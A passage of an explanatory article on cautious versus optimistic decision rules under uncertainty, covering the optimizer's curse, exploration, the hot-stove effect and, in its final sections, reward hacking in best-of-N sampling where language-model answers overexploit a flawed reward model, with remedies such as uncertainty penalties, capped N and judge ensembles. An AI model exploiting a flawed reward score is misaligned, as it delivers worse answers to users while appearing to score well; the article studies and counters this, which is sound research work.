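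This result is less alarming than it sounds because the large ratio is between two tiny regrets. In the problems used for the proof, the two options differ by at least half the range of possible values. With 100 records for each option, the highest-average rule's regret is already about one in a trillion, and the other rule's regret is even smaller.

### When does each rule win?

The three rules need different kinds of data. The LCB rule does well if at least one good option has many records. The UCB rule does well if there is a good option and every worse option has many records, because an option with few records is then probably good. The highest-average rule needs both conditions.

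Xiao and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 options, whose true values were 0.01 apart and whose individual results had a standard deviation of 1. In two sets of problems, either the best or the tenth-best option supplied 30% of the records and the other 99 supplied about 0.7% each. The LCB rule had the lowest regret in both sets. In two further sets, the best option or the ten best had hardly any records, and the UCB rule did best.

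Xiao and colleagues also compared the LCB and UCB rules with only two options. They gave one option more records than the other and varied the difference between their true values from −1 to 1. Each rule won half of the time, LCB when the option with more records was better and UCB when it was worse.

As the number of options grew, the share of problems that the LCB rule won rose rapidly toward 100%. In these simulations, a random half or quarter of the options had many records. If half of ten options are well sampled, the top tenth is a single option, and there is a 50% chance that it is poorly sampled. If half of 100 options are well sampled, the top tenth is ten options, and the chance that all of them are poorly sampled is about 1 in 1,700. So with many options, there is nearly always a good, well-sampled one that the LCB rule can find.

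This result depends on the number of records for each option being unrelated to its quality. Competent people usually choose good options, so those options have more records, which helps the LCB rule further. But a much better drug that has only just become available will have few records, and the LCB rule will reject it. The share of problems won also doesn't measure how much each rule gains or loses, so a rule could win most problems narrowly and still have the higher average regret.

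### Weighting problems by difficulty

Xiao and colleagues looked for a standard that would single out the LCB rule and found one based on how hard it is to predict the best option's value. If an analyst is told which option is best and only has to predict its value, her typical error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records for that option. Xiao and colleagues divide each rule's regret by this error, so a rule must have low regret when the best option is easy to evaluate but can have high regret when it is hard to evaluate.

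By this standard, the LCB rule is nearly optimal and the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the best option has a million records and a second option has one, their true values differ by 0.1, and single results have a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in predicting the best option's value is about 0.001. But the highest-average rule has an average regret of about 0.046, because nearly all the noise comes from the second option's single record. The UCB rule's regret is at least 0.05. The LCB rule, with the deduction that Xiao and colleagues use in their proof, has a regret of about 0.000003.

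The standard discounts the LCB rule's regret in exactly the cases where the rule does worst, because a problem counts as difficult when the best option has few records. One could equally divide regret by the difficulty of evaluating the bad options, which would favour the UCB rule. Xiao and colleagues present their result only as a characterisation of pessimism, and say that caution helps when the data are good enough to predict the best option's value.

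### The best average performance

If the distribution of such options' true values (the prior) is known, rules can instead be judged by their average regret over all the problems that might arise. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, proved that no rule has lower average regret than choosing the option with the highest posterior mean, which is its average true value given the prior and the records. This choice has the highest expected value for any set of records, as does choosing by shrinkage in simple cases, where shrinkage gives the posterior mean.

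The earlier example shows how this fits with the other results. The known option is worth 0.5, and the uncertain one is worth 1 or 0. The average regret now depends on how many options of the uncertain kind are good:

| Rule | 1 in 10 are good | Half are good | 9 in 10 are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | 0.049 | 0.235 | 0.420 |
| Highest average | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| UCB | 0.420 | 0.235 | 0.049 |
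| Highest posterior mean | 0.049 | 0.154 | 0.049 |

If one in ten options is good, choosing by posterior mean selects the uncertain option only when its estimate is above 2.7, which matches the LCB rule with a deduction of 2.2 standard errors. If half are good, choosing by posterior mean matches the highest-average rule, and if nine in ten are good, it matches an optimistic rule that adds 2.2 standard errors. The prior therefore determines the right amount of caution, and a further deduction would only raise the average regret.

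The posterior mean is reliable only if the prior is. Someone who believes that one option in ten is good when nine in ten are will have an average regret of 0.43, higher than any figure in the table. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' example, an analyst who considers all success rates equally likely would value an option with one success in one trial at 2/3, and so repeat the highest-average rule's mistake of choosing it over the sure 1/2. If she knew that such options average 1/4, and weighted this as four imaginary records, she would value it at 0.40 and correctly choose the sure 1/2.

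*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) repeats the conclusion that the posterior mean should always replace pessimism under this standard. The thesis reports that the method still performed well in experiments when the prior was wrong, but it leaves formal guarantees for that case open. The LCB guarantee requires no prior and holds whatever the true values are, as long as the deductions are large enough. However, the LCB rule has higher average regret than the posterior mean whenever a good prior is available.

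A prior can also make up for missing records, which the LCB rule can't do if it treats each option separately. Aouali and colleagues simulated recommendations based on a million ratings of 3,952 films, and grouped the films into five clusters. Each rating then provided some information about similar films, including those with no records. Their method chose better films than methods that treated every film separately. They didn't include the LCB rule in these comparisons, so their case against pessimism rests on the proof alone.

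Hong and colleagues (2023) also used a prior but still recommended pessimism. Aouali and colleagues point out that Hong's group measured regret for one fixed set of records instead of averaging over all possible sets. That difference alone can't justify pessimism, because the proof for the posterior mean holds for each set of records separately. Requiring regret to be small with high probability, instead of on average, could justify it.

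### Does the LCB rule avoid the optimizer's curse?

Xiao and colleagues list avoiding the optimizer's curse among the known advantages of pessimism. This is true in the sense that the chosen option is rarely worse than its lower bound. In the 1,000-option example, the highest-average rule picks an option that is estimated at 1 and yields 0.01, while the LCB rule picks one that has a lower bound of about 0.97 and yields 0.99.

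The lower bound is often a poor forecast, however. To keep the chance of overstating any of m options below δ, Xiao and colleagues' formula deducts √(2 log(m/δ)) standard errors. The next table uses a δ of 5% and assumes that all the options are equally good and equally well sampled:

| Number of options | Deduction (in standard errors) | Error of the highest estimate | Error of its lower bound |
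|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.72 | 0.56 too high | 2.15 too low |
| 10 | 3.26 | 1.54 too high | 1.72 too low |
| 100 | 3.90 | 2.51 too high | 1.39 too low |

With two or ten options, the lower bound is further from the truth on average than the uncorrected estimate. The formula is deliberately cautious. An exact calculation for ten options with normally distributed errors deducts only 2.57 standard errors, but the resulting bound is still about 1.03 standard errors too low on average. Removing the average overestimate takes a deduction of only 1.54 standard errors, and the bound deducts more because it protects against an unusually large error.

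The central estimate for the option the LCB rule picks isn't a safe forecast either. When the options are equally well sampled, the LCB rule picks the same one as the highest-average rule, so its estimate is just as inflated. An analyst who wants both the LCB guarantee and an accurate forecast can combine the rule with sample splitting. This is usually practical when coverage is uneven, because the LCB rule tends to pick options with plenty of records.

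## What does caution cost a decision maker who can still learn?

A hospital that has to choose one drug based on old records can't learn more before it decides. But many decision makers choose repeatedly, and each result adds to their records. An option that looks slightly worse may then be worth trying for the information.

Take the earlier options A (estimate 10, standard error 1) and B (estimate 12, standard error 6). If comparable options average 8, with a standard deviation of 4, the corrected values are 9.88 and 9.23, so someone who chooses only once should take A. Suppose instead that she will face the same choice many times, and that a single trial of B will reveal its true value. On average, the trial yields 0.65 less than choosing A. But there is a 42% chance that B is worth more than 9.88, in which case she can keep choosing it. Averaged over B's possible values, being able to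 switch to B if it proves better gains her about 1.03 on each later choice, so one later choice is enough to make up the expected loss from the trial. If she follows the LCB rule with k = 1, she picks A every time and never finds out what B is worth.

### Why optimism is the standard rule

The usual advice for repeated choice is to follow the optimistic (UCB) rule. With fixed records, its guarantee is useless if the chosen option has only one record. When choices repeat, though, each choice adds a record to the chosen option and shrinks that option's margin of error, b. If b is c/√n for an option with n records, the rule's average regret over N choices among m options is at most roughly 4c√(m/N), which falls towards zero as N grows. The cautious (LCB) rule's limit on regret depends on the b of the best option, which never shrinks if the rule never picks that option.

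Optimism also matters before there are any records. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner with two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 0.1 and the other a reward of 1. The learner starts with an estimate of zero for both and always takes the action with the higher estimate. Its first choice is random, but the chosen action then has the higher estimate, so the learner repeats it forever. Half the time it settles for 0.1, even though its estimate of that action is correct.

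Their remedy adds a bonus to each estimate:

estimate + C / (N + 1)^M

Here N is the number of times the learner has taken the action, and C and M set the size of the bonus and how fast it fades. Suppose both are 1. If the learner takes the poor action first, that action's score becomes 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, while the untried action still scores 1, so the learner tries the good action next and stays with it. If it takes the good action first, that action's score stays above 1, so the learner never tries the poor one.

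The problem is common because a neural network's first estimates are usually close to zero, the lowest possible value when rewards can't be negative. Rashid and colleagues show that starting the network with high estimates doesn't solve it, because training on a few actions also changes the estimates for untried ones, so they keep the bonus separate from the network. Many learners instead take an occasional random action, which is enough when there are only two actions but works poorly when a reward requires a long series of correct moves.

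Language models can also commit early to one option. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had models delegate a task to one of two other agents over 50 rounds, and repeated this 30 times. The UCB rule usually ended up with the better agent. The models tended to choose one agent within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it.

### The hot-stove effect

A learner can also give up on a good option after trying it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot-stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells the story behind the name, in which Mark Twain's cat sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit even on a cold one. Someone who overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, but someone who underestimates it avoids it, so the error persists.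 The effect is strongest for risky options, because they are more likely to produce a very bad result early.

A learner can come to underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 typically shrinks to about 0.17 after the ten extra payoffs, while a first average of −1 typically shrinks only to about −0.67 after the one extra payoff. The final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero, even though every learner simply averages the payoffs she saw.

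Caution makes this worse. The next table adds an LCB with a deduction of one standard error to Denrell's example:

| First two payoffs | Payoffs observed in total | Average estimate | Average LCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero on average | 12 | 0.09 | −0.19 |
| Below zero on average | 3 | −0.38 | −0.95 |
| All learners | | −0.14 | −0.57 |

The true value is 0 in every row. The learners whose estimates are already furthest below 0 also get the largest deduction, because they have the fewest records. The optimizer's curse still applies when a learner chooses, but the learner corrects that error by using the chosen option. Low estimates of options the learner has dropped stay uncorrected.

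Shrinkage does better here, because it raises low estimates towards the average. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners with the right prior have no bias on average, whatever rule they use to stop sampling. If they sample more after good results, most of them still end up with estimates below the prior average, but a minority with higher estimates balance them out.

Denrell and March found that the bias against risky and new options weakens when learners adapt slowly, act imprecisely or remember poorly, because they then return to options that once disappointed them. However, they also persist longer with options that really are bad. Consistent with this, a simulation in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* found that learners became needlessly risk-averse when they gave recent results heavy weight or rarely experimented.

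It is less clear how much of people's caution this explains. In an experiment in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, one option gradually became better or worse. People who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44% of the time when the option was improving and 67% when it was deteriorating. The hot-stove effect would produce this gap, because they couldn't see a neglected option improve. But people who saw the results of both options every time still showed a gap, at 52% and 64%. Missing information therefore seems to account for at most about half of the original gap.

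Trained language models can also stop trying an action too early after a few poor results. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports this behavior in models that learned to imitate the UCB rule, although they often outperformed the rule on average.

### Risk aversion that nobody programmed

In *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, Haupt and Narayanan (2026) prove a stronger result for epsilon-greedy, an algorithm that takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest average payoff so far. Suppose one action always pays the same amount, and the others pay no more on average, with payoffs spread continuously and symmetrically around their averages. Suppose also that ε falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm never stops experimenting, as when ε is 1/t at step t. The probability that it takes the riskless action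 then approaches one, even if a risky action pays exactly as much on average.

This happens because the algorithm's records change at different speeds. Suppose two actions are both worth zero on average. While the risky action's recorded average is above zero, the algorithm takes that action at almost every step, so the average changes quickly and soon falls below zero. While the average is below zero, the algorithm takes the risky action only when it experiments, so the average changes slowly. At step 1,000, with ε at 1/t, the chance of taking the risky action is 99.95% if its average is above zero and 0.05% if it is below. The average therefore spends nearly all its time below zero.

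This preference for the safe action does no harm when the two actions are equally good, but it sacrifices substantial reward when the risky one is better. Epsilon-greedy eventually finds the better action, but in one of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations it was still taking the inferior safe action more than half the time after 1,000 steps. They suggest that a lender using such an algorithm might keep turning down applicants from a group with more variable credit histories, even if those applicants were more likely to repay.

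They propose two repairs. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability that the algorithm would take that action at the time, so payoffs from actions it was unlikely to take count for more. They prove that this removes the preference when there are two actions, both averaging zero and one of them riskless, if the algorithm experiments enough. In their simulations, the repair failed when they added a third action or let ε fall as fast as 1/t. Dividing by the probability itself made the algorithm prefer the risky action, even though it gives an unbiased estimate of each payoff.

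The other repair, optimism, adds ρ√(log t / n) to the average of an action with n records, so the algorithm returns to actions it has neglected. With a large enough ρ, the algorithm takes equally good actions equally often, however many there are. When Haupt and Narayanan set ρ to only 0.02, the preference for the riskless action returned.

### An option missing from the records

An agent trained on fixed records may still be able to learn once it is in use. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested this with two options. The records cover only one of them, which has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1. They trained a group of models on the records and used the disagreement between the models to measure uncertainty, which was about ten times higher for the unseen option.

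An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chose the known option, regardless of the unseen option's true value. A Bayesian agent had no such penalty. It trained on the full range of values possible under the models and learned to test the unseen option briefly before committing. It earned slightly less than the penalised agent when the unseen option was worse than the known one, and much more when it was better.

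A simple plan gives an idea of the amounts involved. Suppose an agent has 100 choices. It tries the unseen option ten times, then switches to it for good if it paid at least six times, and otherwise returns to the known option:

| True chance that the unseen option pays | Earnings from the known option alone | Earnings from testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 47 |
| 80% | 50 | 79 |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 50 | 60 |

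The last row depends on the prior. If the people who made the records avoided the second option because they knew it was poor, testing it would lose money on average. The gain also requires an agent that can change its choice based on the results it sees. An agent that has to commit to one option for all 100 choices would expect 50 from either.

### Long simulated plans instead of a penalty

Ni and colleagues then built a practical version, NEUBAY, for simulated robots that run, handle objects or find their way through mazes. It learns 100 models of the robot's surroundings from the records and practises inside them. Without a penalty, such methods usually overestimate badly. An agent values an action by adding up simulated rewards for H steps and then adding a learned estimate of everything that comes afterwards:

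value = simulated rewards for H steps + γ^H × estimate of the rest

Here γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. The learned estimate is the part most prone to overestimation, because the agent picks actions for which the estimate is high, and each round of training then builds on the result. A longer simulation gives the estimate less weight. With a γ of 0.99, an overestimate of 100 in the learned estimate adds 95 to the computed value when the simulation runs for 5 steps, 53 when it runs for 64 and less than 1 when it runs for 512.

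Small errors in a model accumulate over a long simulation. NEUBAY therefore ends a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It still uses uncertainty, but to limit the length of a simulation rather than to lower the value of an action. Its simulations commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement threshold, which shortened the simulations, the average score on one group of 12 datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agent's estimates rose far above what it achieved.

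Across 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY set new best average scores on seven, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. Conservative methods still had higher averages on every group of tasks:

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method that also learns a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running robots, narrower data (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
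| Robotic hand (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The results depended on the data, much as the theory for fixed records would suggest. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets from poor behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 from better behaviour that covered a moderate range of actions. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with decent behaviour but narrow coverage. With such data, staying close to what the recorded agent did is already a good plan, and there is little information for modelling anything else.

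Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY, which is a cleaner test than comparing it with other methods. A small penalty barely changed the average score for the running robots in D4RL, while the largest cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one of those datasets, though, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty hurt performance, so narrow coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a penalty will help. Ni and colleagues advise restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

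All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the agent in the real task and reported the best result. This practice is common in the field, but it is another case of picking the highest estimate, and it requires the live testing that learning from fixed records is supposed to avoid.

### Risk-averse goals and cautious learning

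An agent that should avoid rare disasters, even if its average performance is worse, doesn't necessarily have to be cautious while it learns. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a simulated maze with two paths to the goal. The long path always incurs a cost of 4. The short path normally costs 2, but 20 if a guard is there. The limit is 5, and a risk-averse agent has to respect it even in the worst 5% of its attempts. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit, but its worst cases are far above it, so a risk-averse agent should take the long path.

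An agent that considered only average costs always took the short path. The standard risk-averse agent learned to take the long path in six of ten training runs, and in only three of ten when the chance of a guard was 10%. It could get stuck taking neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and then explored too little to correct the mistake, which would be a hot-stove effect.

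The paper's own agent has the same risk-averse goal, but during training it favors actions whose rewards might be high and whose costs might be low. It found the long path in 100% of runs in one condition and 80% in the other. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, but the agent also reached the solution faster in both. The method doesn't make the agent safe during training, so it is better suited to a simulator than to a real building with guards.

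### When a trial can't be reversed

Optimism works because later gains can make up for early mistakes. Suppose trying B carries a probability p of ruin, after which the decision maker earns nothing. If she has one later choice, the trial is worthwhile only if p is below about 3.5%. With more choices ahead the threshold rises, but never above about 9.4%, because a longer future increases both the possible gain from learning and the possible loss from ruin. B's standard error of 6 gives no information about p, so if she lowers B's estimated value based on that error, she may reject harmless trials and accept ruinous ones.

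If a decision maker knows nothing about an untried action, no rule can protect her. The action could lead to permanent paradise or permanent disaster, so either trying it or avoiding it could be a grave mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any guarantee needs a further assumption, such as access to a mentor who knows which actions are safe.

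*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) assumes instead that similar situations have similar results. In each round, the agent either follows a procedure that works in familiar cases or does nothing and gets zero. Following the procedure can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. There is a fixed limit on how much its value changes per unit of distance between cases. If that limit is 0.1, following the procedure 20 units from a familiar case loses less than 2, which a few good rounds can make up for. Following it 10,000 units away could lose almost 1,000.

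Caution is provably necessary in this setting. If the distances vary so widely that they have no finite average, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The cautious agent experiments only within a limited distance of familiar cases, and stops where the evidence already shows harm. Its average regret falls towards zero for any fixed distribution of cases, although the guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of features describing a case increases. If every case is extremely unfamiliar, however, no agent can guarantee that its average regret will fall, because acting risks disaster and not acting provides no information.

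*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that an action it has neglected has become valuable. Any event that it could repeatedly bring about will therefore eventually happen or become impossible. If the agent could destroy itself, it will end up either destroyed or so restricted that it no longer can.

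The theorem assumes that the agent can't find a way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, since it could then stop exploring. It also defines success weakly, comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent caught in a permanent trap therefore counts as performing optimally, because nothing it could do there would help. The theorem doesn't cover agents that give up the guarantee, or that know enough beforehand to rule out some environments. Most people, for example, know that poisons are bad for their health without having to try each one.

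## Does penalising uncertainty stop a flawed score from being exploited?

Trial and error corrects an estimate only if the learner sees the true result. That result is often unavailable when choosing among a language model's answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The reward model is a second model, trained to predict a quality that is impractical to check each time, such as correctness or helpfulness.

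Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2023 that true quality may rise and then fall as N grows, even though the winning score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain the fall, because random errors of the same typical size usually inflate the winning score without making the choice worse.

### Why quality can fall as N grows

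Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the fall by comparing the scores of correct and wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers average 0. The table gives the chance that the top-scoring answer is correct:

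| Answers (N) | Wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 | Wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% |
| 8 | 81% | 64% |
| 64 | 92% | 50% |
| 512 | 96% | 28% |

When the wrong answers' scores vary more, correct answers usually win in a small sample because they score higher on average. In a large sample, wrong answers usually win because they produce most of the extreme scores. Yano and colleagues estimate that the balance shifts at around

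N = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

This gives about 7 here, close to the actual peak. They also collected scores from six recent reward models, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) give a more general condition in *Whether or Where?*. Quality can fall as N grows only if answers with higher scores are worse on average somewhere in the range of scores. The top of the range matters most, because with 64 answers the winner already has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of scores.

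If the errors are unrelated to quality, the result depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and an answer scores 6. Its error must be 5 if it is good and 6 if it is bad. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller error is about 245 times as likely, so the answer is probably good. If the errors are heavy-tailed, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the smaller error is only about twice as likely. At a score of 51, it is only 8% more likely. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and for a large enough N the chosen answer is no better than a random one.

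Gui and colleagues show that selection can do worse than a random choice when errors are largest on bad answers, even if the errors are normally distributed. The last column of the table gives an example.

They then looked for this failure in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One of these reward models was most accurate at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points less accurate at N = 32. Three others did worse than a random choice at every N above 1. The failure therefore looks rare in this range, but a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores would have little effect until N was in the hundreds.

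### Penalising unusual answers

A natural remedy is to apply the LCB rule to the scores, but a reward model doesn't report a standard error. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a measure of how unusual an answer is instead. They reason that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike the ones it was trained on. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the numbers that an intermediate layer of the reward model computes for each answer.
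2. Train a small network to predict these numbers, using ordinary answers that the language model wrote to practice questions. This doesn't require anyone to mark the answers.
3. For a new answer, calculate the network's squared prediction error, which tends to be large if the answer is unusual.
4. Choose the answer for which the score minus λ times this error is highest.

They tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks), with up to 512 answers per question. The practice questions came only from GSM8K. Each cell gives the peak accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

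| Test | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the score with the penalty prevented most of the decline. But nearly all of the improvement at N = 512 came from the penalty, which raised accuracy by 8.8 points on its own. Adding the score raised it by only another 0.8.

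Used alone, the penalty picks the most typical answer and ignores the score. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, this worked better than combining the penalty with the score. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model becoming less reliable on harder or unfamiliar questions, so that using its score led to worse choices. The BigBench-Hard results fit this explanation, since choosing by score alone did very badly there.

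A larger λ would have brought the combination closer to the penalty alone. But to choose λ well, a user has to know how unreliable the score is on the questions at hand, and the penalty was meant to supply that information. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 76.0% when the penalty had 40% of the weight, 81.0% when it had 80%, and 79.8% when it had 100%.

The penalty may also work partly by favouring answers in a familiar format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was large because the answer lacked the required final line. Ranking correctly formatted answers higher can raise accuracy without detecting any faulty reasoning.

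All these results come from one language model with 3 billion parameters, and most of them used the same small reward model. They show that such a penalty can prevent a severe decline, but not how often it would help a larger model or one with a better reward model.

The size of the penalty also depends on the network that makes the predictions. A larger network had about half the prediction error of a smaller one on ordinary answers, but accuracy at the largest N was lower with the larger network (80.2%, compared with 82.2%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger network also predicted unusual answers well, which made them harder to detect.

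### Limiting how strongly the score can select

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what happens when a reward model is accurate on average. Suppose true quality and scores both range from 0 to 1, and a reward model is exactly right except on 1 answer in 10,000, which is worthless but scores 1. Its average squared error is only 0.0001. But in a sample of N = 10,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is of this kind and has the highest score.

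Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that the regret of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + ε√N

Here ε is the square root of the average squared error, and C is higher when good answers are rarer in the language model's output. As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to include a good answer, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to include a badly overrated one. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1.03 for 10 answers, 0.20 for 100 and 1.00 for 10,000.

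The alternative method limits how much more often it can return an answer than the language model would write that answer. It uses a threshold score and returns answers that score above it with a probability proportional to the excess. It chooses the threshold so that the average excess equals a parameter β, counting answers below the threshold as zero.

Suppose that about 90% of answers are worthless and score 0, 10% are good and score 0.8, and 1 in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1. With a β of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.30, so an answer that scores 1 is only 1.4 times as likely to be accepted as one that scores 0.8. The method therefore returns an overrated answer about 0.14% of the time, however large N is. Best-of-N returns one 99% of the time when N is 50,000.

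Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed β, expected quality stays above a certain floor however large N becomes. Quality can still fall towards this floor if it starts higher. The best β depends on C and ε, which the user usually doesn't know.

Yu and colleagues call this method too conservative, although Adam Block worked on both papers. They object that it holds back all rare answers equally, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. In the example, if the rare answer that scores 1 really were the best, the method would still return it only 0.14% of the time.

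Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and N = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer:

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Huang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
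| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Caution made a large difference only with the weakest reward model, which is also the one Yu and colleagues mainly used. Huang and colleagues reported their own method at its best β, but many of the differences across all their tests were still not statistically significant.

### Finding the peak

Someone who can check the true quality of a sample of answers can measure where quality starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this hedging. Its HedgeTune algorithm finds the best N using a set of answers that have both a true quality score and a flawed one. It can also tune softer rules, such as picking an answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where a low λ gives a nearly random choice and a high λ gives best-of-N.

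The test used 60,000 answers to one question and artificial scores that were right except at the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. When only the top 5% of scores were wrong and N was above roughly 50, the tuned rule chose answers about 10% better than those chosen by best-of-N.

HedgeTune looks for a single peak, which is safe if average quality changes direction only once as the score rises. But Gui and colleagues' analysis allows quality to change direction as many times with N as it does with the score.

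Gui and colleagues tested a similar approach on their public data, using sample splitting to set a limit on N and measure its effect. In the six combinations where the top scores were misleading, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with N = 32. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was 0.9 points. Unlike a penalty, a limit on N is based directly on evidence that the scores are wrong, but setting it requires questions with checkable answers.

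Yano and colleagues propose a way to limit N without checking any answers. Their method divides a question's scores into two groups, assumes the answers in the group with the higher average are correct, and uses the formula above to decide when to stop sampling. With one reward model, this saved computation and improved accuracy on datasets where best-of-N eventually became less accurate. But if wrong answers score higher on average, the method treats them as correct.

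### Errors that every judge shares

The main objection to penalising uncertainty is that it helps only if the penalty is large where the score is wrong. An unusual answer may be excellent, and a reward model can be wrong about ordinary answers too. If the reward model overrates long answers and long answers are common, a network trained on ordinary answers will predict them well, so they get only a small penalty.

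Another common measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among several reward models. Thomas Coste and colleagues showed in 2023 that using an ensemble of reward models can reduce overoptimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that year that ensembles don't eliminate it, because all the models share some errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal shared errors. Suppose J judges have errors with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ between any two of them. Then

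variance of the average score's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The table gives the square roots of both quantities for five judges with σ = 1:

| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the average score | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
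| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

As the judges' errors become more correlated, their average becomes less reliable, but they also disagree less. A penalty on disagreement may therefore be smallest when the average is least reliable. Adding judges helps only up to a point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average never falls below 0.71 times that of a single judge, however many judges there are.

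No calculation on the judges' scores can correct a bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives long answers 2 points too many, the scores are the same as if long answers really were 2 points better. Only outside evidence, such as a check of whether the answers are correct, can distinguish the two cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As an ensemble grows, a model trained on its average score approaches the best possible model if the members' errors cancel out, but if the members share a bias, it approaches a model that is optimal for the biased score.

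Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges, with 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. For about 37% of the questions, at least one answer was correct. Choosing by the plain average score found a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement found one for 10.8%, a difference of one question. No other way of combining the judges was clearly better than the plain average either. Using all five judges beat using one by an average of 2.8 points. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the questions in a single attempt, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from the penalty.

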